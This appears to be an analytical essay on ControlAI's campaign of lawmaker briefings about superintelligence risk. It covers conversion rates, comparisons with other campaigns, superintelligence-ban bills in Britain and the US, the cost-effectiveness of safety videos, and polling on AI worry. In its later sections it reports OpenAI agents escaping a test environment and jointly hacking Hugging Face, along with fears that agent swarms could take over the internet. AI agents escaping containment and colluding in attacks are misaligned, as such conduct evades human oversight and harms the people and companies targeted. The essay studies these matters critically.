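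That rate excludes anyone who signed without a meeting or before it began. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings. If all of them count towards the rate, they produced about 78 signatures (48.5% of 160), which leaves about 47 from people who signed without first being briefed. lgonza credits emails from constituents with 5 to 10 of these, and many of the others may have followed colleagues. That is encouraging for a campaign that hopes to spread by example, but it weakens the case that the campaign spreads understanding, because more than a third of the signatories may have signed before ControlAI explained anything to them.

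The rise in the conversion rate is hard to interpret. About 23 of the first 70 people signed, or a third, so the next 90 meetings must have produced about 55 signatures, a rate of roughly 60%. The briefers may have improved with practice, but by then supporters were also introducing their colleagues, who were probably easier to persuade than strangers, and AI was in the news more often.

The rate also covers only people who agreed to meet. Suppose a campaign writes to 600 politicians, 100 of them accept a meeting and 50 sign. Half of the politicians it met have signed, but only about 8% of those it wrote to.

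ControlAI has used the same method abroad. In Canada, lgonza reports, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and several hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. ControlAI claims to have briefed more than 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025, a total that combines politicians and their employees, and to have helped constituents send over 195,000 messages. The work in Germany is at an early stage, and lgonza gives no figures for it. Apart from the Canadian hearings, these results measure the campaign's activity, and they show that lawmakers in other countries will also agree to meet.

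### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures is a lot. They count 16 months of work, which gives about 94 signatures a year. About three employees worked full-time on briefing British parliamentarians, so that is about 31 signatures a year per employee. The table shows the same calculation for the other campaigns, using lgonza's estimates of supporters, duration and staff.

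| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters per year | Per full-time parliamentary adviser, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on superintelligence | 94 | 31 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 118 | 6 to 12 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 17 to 29 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a particular climate and nature bill | 45 | 22 to 45 |
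| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters against net zero policies | 17 | 8 to 33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a group of MPs | 9 | 2 to 3 |
| Results UK | Joined cross-party groups on development | 9 | 1 to 2 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed a pledge for local councillors | 1,152 councillors in two months | Not comparable |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Promised to vote with the climate in mind | 223,737 members of the public in a year | Not comparable |

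ControlAI is near the top on both measures. lgonza also concludes that direct briefings won more endorsements per adviser than grassroots campaigns such as Zero Hour, but the estimate of Zero Hour's staff is too rough to show which campaign was more efficient. lgonza puts its parliamentary staff at one or two people, which works out to about 45 supporters a year per person if there was one and 22 if there were two.

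The rate also depends on the start date. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says the briefings began that September. Counting from September gives 20 months, 75 signatures a year and 25 per adviser.

Averaging signatures over a campaign's whole life also favours new campaigns, because the most willing people sign first. If ControlAI gained no signatures over the next four years, its average would fall to about 23 a year, roughly half of Zero Hour's. lgonza's comparison is therefore better evidence of how fast a campaign can start than of how many signatures it will eventually win.

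The campaigns also asked for different things. Signing a parliamentary motion requires almost no commitment from an MP, as lgonza acknowledges. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as a high commitment, which seems a little generous, since the statement names no bill and its signatories were asking the government to keep its own promise. The word "extinction" did make signing riskier, at least for the first few signatories. Zero Hour's supporters had to endorse a specific bill.

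ControlAI also started with somewhat more advantages than lgonza suggests. In the comparison, lgonza lists six, including public sentiment on the issue, and says ControlAI had none of them. But the polls that leticiagarcia was taking to her meetings showed large majorities for regulation. Few of the people polled had probably thought about superintelligence, but an MP who signed was hardly defying the voters.

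lgonza and the co-author, who have ties to ControlAI, picked the eight campaigns themselves. They chose well-known and fairly successful ones, so the comparison isn't rigged in an obvious way. They are also frank that some parliamentarians might have reached the same view without a briefing. Still, they conclude that funding ControlAI's outreach is likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. To support that, they would need to estimate how much a signature lowers the risk, and they don't.

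### What randomised experiments show

To find out what a briefing changes, researchers have to brief randomly chosen politicians and compare them with others. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues did this in Brazil, in experiments involving 2,150 municipalities (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). In one, mayors were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the chance that a municipality would send such letters by 10 percentage points.

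This is good evidence that explaining a research finding to a politician can change what a government does. Of every 100 mayors who heard about the letters, about ten acted when they otherwise would not have.

AI regulation is a much harder case. A mayor can order the letters alone, whereas a backbench MP needs the support of hundreds of colleagues and usually the government. Hardly anyone has a reason to oppose the letters, which are cheap and bring in money, but limits on AI could cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal. Researchers had already tested the letters, whereas nobody has tested a ban on superintelligence, and a successful ban would produce no visible result. So a briefing on AI would probably change policy less often than the Brazilian one did, though it might matter far more when it succeeded.

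Information about voters can also influence politicians. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a proposal before the state legislature, and gave a randomly chosen half of the lower house's members the results for their own districts. Those members became more likely to vote in line with local opinion. ControlAI's polls may therefore account for some of a briefing's effect, although an MP learns less from a national figure than from a local one.

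*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four other experiments, in two American state legislatures, in which lobbying had no detectable effect. The method can fail, and a campaign that counts only its successes would have trouble noticing when it does.

No comparable experiment on AI risk seems to exist, but ControlAI or another group could run one with almost no extra work, because it can't meet every MP at once anyway. If it had never contacted 400 of the 650 MPs, it could invite 200 of them, chosen at random, in spring and the rest in autumn. Over the summer, someone outside the group would count how many in each half had signed, spoken in a debate or put a question to a minister. The count should include invited MPs who refused a meeting, since leaving them out would bring back self-selection.

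MPs talk to each other, so some of those still waiting for a briefing would hear the argument from colleagues, making the briefings look less effective than they were. This is a real flaw, particularly for a campaign that relies on MPs following their colleagues' example, but the result would still be much better evidence than a conversion rate.

### From a signature to a law

The parliamentarian who interrupted García Martínez to ask what to do raised a good question. It is harder to answer for superintelligence than for a problem like poor bus service, because no single lawmaker can do much about superintelligence. ControlAI answers with a series of steps in which a signature leads to a public statement and then to action in Parliament.

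The statements came fairly quickly. In December 2025 some MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a ban on superintelligence. In January 2026 peers raised the threat in two House of Lords debates, one about an international moratorium, and asked ministers whether the government would consider a ban. lgonza counts 20 public statements on extinction risk resulting from the briefings. Even if each came from a different person, only about one signatory in six made one.

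The first attempt to change the law was an amendment called NC12. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with ControlAI's input, and a cross-party group of MPs tabled it on 18 March 2026 as an addition to a government bill on cyber security. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale loss of life or disruption to critical infrastructure. It would also have required the minister to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

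The Commons had not yet considered NC12 in May, and it almost certainly never became part of the bill. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that in September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar last-resort power as an amendment to the same bill. He would have had little reason to do so if MPs had already added one. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has since rejected the idea of a kill switch.

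On 8 September 2026 Sobel then introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* reports that ControlAI drafted it. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, signed a letter asking the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

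The letter is stronger evidence of commitment than the original statement because it asked for a ban instead of regulation in general and named a bill that the government opposed. Dozens of British lawmakers were evidently willing to go beyond their government's position. It isn't clear how many of them ControlAI had briefed. By September, OpenAI's agents had also hacked Hugging Face, which may have persuaded some of them more than any meeting did.

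Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Such private members' bills rarely become law without government support, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue. Britain evidently still had no ban six days later, when the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to open a Commons debate by calling for one more time for restrictions and binding rules. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes it as the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. (Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced one for 26 October, so the date may have slipped.)

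Speeches like Lake's could be a free test of understanding, since anyone can read the official record and note whether each speaker explains why developers might lose control of AI or only repeats that experts are worried. Before the debate, Lake told his local newspaper that AI systems had hacked companies and that an engineer had warned of an existential threat, but he didn't say why the systems behave this way. A newspaper quote leaves little room for an explanation, so a full speech would be a fairer test.

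In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version the next day. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that a new federal department would oversee AI, and that developers of systems above a set level of computing power would have to stop work until the department had staff and safety rules. Under the bill, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Each chamber sent its version to a committee.

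ControlAI had some part in this. Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, an article on the Turkish news site Mynet, describes ControlAI as an adviser on the American bill. But Sanders and Casar clearly didn't just copy ControlAI's draft, because it would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue, whereas they also want the pause.

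Sanders plans to bring the bill back when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Its chances are poor. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, writes that most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56 seats. Wiblin, who wants Congress to act, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection, have a better chance of reaching those totals.

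Lawmakers writing a law, unlike those signing a statement, also have to decide what counts as superintelligence. Sobel's bill defines it as a system that could seriously damage national security by displacing or bypassing the human authorities. Nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance whether a new system could do that, which is presumably why the bill would also let the government restrict "precursors". The American bill covers AI that surpasses people in most fields or could take actions that disempower humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

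After a 45-minute briefing, an MP could reasonably decide that the danger deserves a law, but would struggle to judge whether either definition works. Outside groups often help write private members' bills, which is proper. Still, an MP who learned about the risk from ControlAI and then supported Sobel's bill would be relying on the same group's view of both the problem and the remedy. MPs would benefit from hearing officials, independent lawyers and critics of the bill before a vote.

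Burnham's officials had more influence on his own change of mind. On 30 November 2026 he read a committee of MPs parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. According to *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that nobody knew how far this would go. It also said that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it remained "highly uncertain" about this. These passages amount to a very short introduction to loss of control, and they are more careful about uncertainty than ControlAI's statement.

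The letter was not the only influence on Burnham. Days earlier, a cyberattack had hit the government department that pays benefits and pensions, and Burnham thought the attackers had used AI. One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* says it took both the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised" about AI. Burnham also credited his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, with greatly improving everyone's understanding of the issues within a few months, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Prime ministers naturally praise their own ministers, but a colleague who explains AI every week has a clear advantage over a visitor with 45 minutes. ControlAI had also briefed the Prime Minister's office before Burnham took over.

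Burnham didn't adopt the ban. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists what he wants other countries to agree on, including human control of AI, openness about its risks and independent checks on developers. Later that week, a radio presenter asked Narayan about human extinction, a term that was expected to put politicians off. LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* reports that he said he was "incredibly worried about it". He then argued that, in the long term, Britain could reduce the risks only by building the technology itself.

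## Whether public opinion follows the materials or the news

Burnham took AI more seriously after a cyberattack and a letter from officials, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The same problem arises with the public, which had access to more explanations of AI risk in 2025 and 2026 and also heard more alarming news. In the United States, the best-measured rise in general worry about AI came before the events of summer 2026. Worry about extinction almost certainly rose between late 2024 and September 2026, but no published poll shows whether books, videos or news caused the rise.

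### What books and videos reach, and what they cost

Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, and the book appeared on the *New York Times* bestseller list on 5 October. It sold well enough to make the list, but the list doesn't give sales figures, and some buyers don't finish the books they buy. Far more people probably saw the title, which states the book's conclusion without its reasons, than read the 256 pages.

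Video audiences are easier to measure. Abramovitch's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* estimated how much viewing time various channels got per dollar spent. Abramovitch helps allocate grants for Manifund, which funds such videos and was considering a fellowship for creators, so both had reason to hope the videos were good value.

The costs vary widely. AI in Context spent about $126,000 on one video, including staff time. All of AI Species' videos together cost about $200,000, half of which was the value of its creator's time. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, reported nearly $4.4 million in grants, about a quarter more than Abramovitch first estimated.

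Abramovitch divides these costs into a measure of viewing time:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching, and the last three are ratings. The audience rating is 1 for an average person and higher for more influential people. The fidelity rating measures how well a video conveys its message, with the average Robert Miles video set at 1. The message rating runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the video matches what the rater wants viewers to hear.

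Miles's channel shows how much the ratings matter. Abramovitch estimated that people had watched it for 31.6 million minutes and that it had cost about $1 million over ten years, or roughly 32 minutes per dollar. A creator who commented on the analysis said Abramovitch rated Miles's audience at 12. If the message scores a full 1, the ratings raise the figure to about 380 adjusted minutes per dollar.

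Abramovitch concludes that good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with about 8 minutes for paying YouTube to promote an existing video. But the 8 minutes are unadjusted. Without the ratings, Miles's channel did about four times as well as advertising, instead of nearly fifty times. (The advertising figure also leaves out the cost of making the video, which would widen the gap.)

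The underlying data are also questionable. The same commenter said that their short videos had cost $8,000, not the $24,000 Abramovitch had listed, and that Abramovitch had underestimated the videos' viewing time by a factor of ten. Correcting both figures raised the videos' score from 18 to 389. The commenter added that people watched only about 12% of their most popular podcasts, whereas Abramovitch had assumed 33%, and that some creators paid for advertising to increase their views. Another reader applied the formula to a 27-minute short film with 507,000 views and got 228 minutes per dollar before any ratings, but this counted a $20,000 prize as the film's whole cost.

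Funders may still rely on such figures. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* describes a paid, full-time, three-month program for 20 people and states that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 viewer-minutes.

Minutes watched also don't measure how much viewers understood. Suppose 60 people each watch the first minute of a video and three others each watch 20 minutes of it. Each group watches for a total of 60 minutes, but only the three had time to hear why developers might lose control of AI, and even they may not all have been paying attention. The fidelity rating doesn't solve this, because Abramovitch rated the videos and didn't test the viewers. A better measure would be the cost per person who learned something. If a $10,000 video had 50,000 viewers, and tests showed that it taught 2% of them to explain the risk, it would have cost $10 per person taught.

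Miles's channel is successful, but its 31.6 million minutes would come to about seven seconds for each adult in the United States, which is too little to change a national poll directly. The videos could still matter if the right people were watching. A few people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety partly because of them.

### Repeated polls

Mixing different survey questions can easily create a dramatic but misleading trend. In February and March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Around the start of June, Jain's survey found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction. In mid-September, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), a Politico poll of 2,064 adults found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Later that month, Quinnipiac reported that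 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. A person can think extinction unlikely and still call the risk moderate or be somewhat concerned about it, so plotting these four numbers together would wrongly suggest that concern fell in spring and then nearly tripled over the summer.

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare, but a few pollsters have repeated questions. YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth", first surveying 20,810 adults in April 2023, then 1,989 that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reports the result from late 2024, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the latest figures by ideology. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) includes two repeated questions,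 Gallup has repeated one on jobs, and Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026) compares two Quinnipiac polls.

| What US adults said | Earlier | First half of 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024) | No figure | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
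| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March) | 53% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% (2021) | 52% (June) | No figure |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64% (2024) | 71% (June) | No figure |

In 2026, 79% of Gallup's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. Gallup's question doesn't quite fit these columns.

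No similar series tracks support for regulation over the summer. In a poll that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) found that 48% wanted AI to be much more regulated and 27% somewhat more. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards in September, but it asked a different question, so the higher figure doesn't show that support increased.

The 11-point rise in the second row happened before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. So did most of the growth in concern that Pew Research Center found among people aged 30 and over, which came between 2021 and 2023. Concern among adults under 30 kept growing after that, and by June 2026, 55% of them were more concerned than excited about AI. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 61% to 73% in two years. That is a simpler explanation for their growing concern than videos about AI risk, though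 the videos may have contributed, since young people watch a lot of online video.

Worry about extinction, by contrast, fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, even though AI was improving and the number of introductions was growing. Chance alone does not easily explain a drop that large, but the April 2023 question came after two others, which may have affected the answers. By September 2026 both liberals and conservatives were above the 36% recorded for all adults in late 2024, so overall concern had almost certainly risen again. It is hard to tell why, because those roughly 21 months included the book, many new videos, better AI models and several hacking incidents.

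The split by ideology is more puzzling. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. Concern then rose by 19 points among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives. If people had only been reacting to the same news or new models, concern should have changed by more similar amounts in the two groups. People may trust different messengers or look to their party's leaders, and President Trump has been dismissive of such concerns.

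### The summer and autumn of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Common Dreams reports that they worked together for days and that nobody stopped them until Hugging Face raised the alarm. METR, a research non-profit, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Later, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter calling on the industry to slow down and the government to step in.

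The warning that spread furthest came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he announced his resignation on social media, writing that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Common Dreams reported that the post had 153 million views in 36 hours. One person can account for several views, and many views were probably glances. Still, if each lasted ten seconds, people spent about 25 million minutes on the post, slightly less than the estimate for Miles's channel over ten years.

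A few hours later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown. He argued that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

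The warnings continued into the autumn. Geoffrey Hinton warned Congress that it had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams. Alexander Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity might lose control of it. In London, people marched against the risk of extinction from AI. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein disagreed, replying that there was no risk of superintelligence coming and that the danger lay in the people who control the technology.

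Polls taken before and after these events don't show a general jump in worry. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life fell from 55% in March to 53% in September, which sampling error could easily explain. However, someone who has just read Coxon's post may fear for humanity and still find AI useful at work, so that question would probably miss the effect. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found growing worry at the time of the September warnings, though the rise could have begun earlier.

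People were cautious about AI by mid-September. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that people preferred to slow AI down. Very few wanted to stop it altogether, because most thought the United States had to stay ahead of China and many hoped for medical discoveries. Neither poll shows what people would have said in June.

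### How lawmakers reacted

Lawmakers and aides in both parties told Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, that before Coxon's resignation many members of Congress cared about AI mainly because voters disliked data centres. Coxon's resignation post changed what members talked about within days. The Indian Express reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to "wake up", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Senator Ted Cruz pointed to planned legislation on catastrophic risks.

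On 10 September a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, adding that his concern was losing to China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called Coxon's warnings a media operation meant to frighten the public. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, blamed the cyber-security industry for stirring up fear.

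Trump had evidently heard the claim and rejected it, so a clearer account of how developers train AI might not change his mind. His view also affects other people's choices. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cyber-security agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that officials were afraid of getting ahead of the president, and that technology executives phoned him when they disliked a proposed policy.

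Congress didn't act quickly either. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, sent members home to campaign for the midterm elections, although more than 100 Democrats had asked him to cancel the recess so they could work on AI safeguards. By November, Representative Yassamin Ansari was asking how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry.

Much of the legislation under discussion predated Coxon's post. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the Frontier Act, which would require independent evaluation of the most advanced models. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, also said in July that a bill he was writing would cover catastrophic risks. So the post seems to have made lawmakers more willing to talk about the danger, but they already had ideas about what to do.

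### Three explanations

One explanation is that news events change opinion. This fits Congress well, because lawmakers from both parties reacted to Coxon within days. It may also fit the YouGov series, since the high reading of April 2023 came soon after an open letter calling for a pause in AI development made the news. It fits the Hugging Face incident less well. That incident was serious, but most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of it, perhaps because a swarm of agents escaping from a test is a much more complicated story than a man leaving his job because he thinks everyone might die.

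Materials may also prepare people to make sense of events. Marian's booklet didn't worry her in March, but she learned enough from it to see why the summer's news mattered. A survey in March would have found no effect on her concern, and one in September would have shown concern that seemed to come from the news. Something similar may have happened in Congress, since a bill proposed on 23 July must have taken some earlier thought. Representative Josh Gottheimer's comments give this view some support. He called the Hugging Face attack a real warning sign and also stressed the need to educate lawmakers regularly.

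This explanation is harder to apply to the general public, because few people can have seen any one introduction. News articles also explain the risks. Sanger and Volz, for example, describe self-improving AI and agents that act against human intentions in the same article that reports Trump's reply. Amodei's essay was both a news event and a short introduction. At 3,800 words, it takes about as long to read as *A case for AI safety*. It was news because of Amodei's job, which may also limit its effect, since 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

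Visible progress in AI could explain both the materials and the events. Better models can break into more companies, and they give researchers more reason to resign and writers more to warn about. People also notice AI at work and in their electricity bills. Birnbaum reports that in March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year before, and 65% opposed a data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Visible progress is the most convincing explanation for the rise in general worry, which people can feel without any theory about superintelligence. It explains concern about extinction less well, because that concern fell between 2023 and late 2024 while the models improved.

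Progress in AI probably explains general worry about it, and events probably explain the attention of Congress. The materials may have helped some lawmakers and their staff, but there is no sign that they have changed the results of any national poll.

### Data that could separate them

Pollsters could learn much more by interviewing the same people before and after an event and recording what they had read, watched or heard. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts.

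| Explanation | Saw an introduction before the event | Only heard the news | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events do the work | Concern jumps | Concern jumps about as much | Little change |
| Materials prepare people | Concern jumps further, and people can explain the event | A smaller jump | Little change |
| Both follow visible progress | A slow rise with no jump | The same slow rise | The same slow rise, if they notice AI in daily life |

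The Annenberg Public Policy Center has already done half of such a study. It interviewed 1,241 Americans in February and March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July, the day after those interviews ended, that its own agents were probably responsible for the incident. Another round with the same people would allow a clean before-and-after comparison on any question that Annenberg repeated.

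Annenberg would have to add questions about what people had seen, and people might misremember. It could include a made-up book title to find out how many people claim to have read things they haven't. It would also need a larger sample. If 5% of the 1,241 respondents had seen an introduction, that would be only 62 people, and the margin of error for that group would be 12 percentage points.

A randomised experiment with a 16-minute introduction would also avoid self-selection. A researcher could run it in spring, wait for the next incident, and then ask both groups what had happened, why it had happened, and how worried they were.
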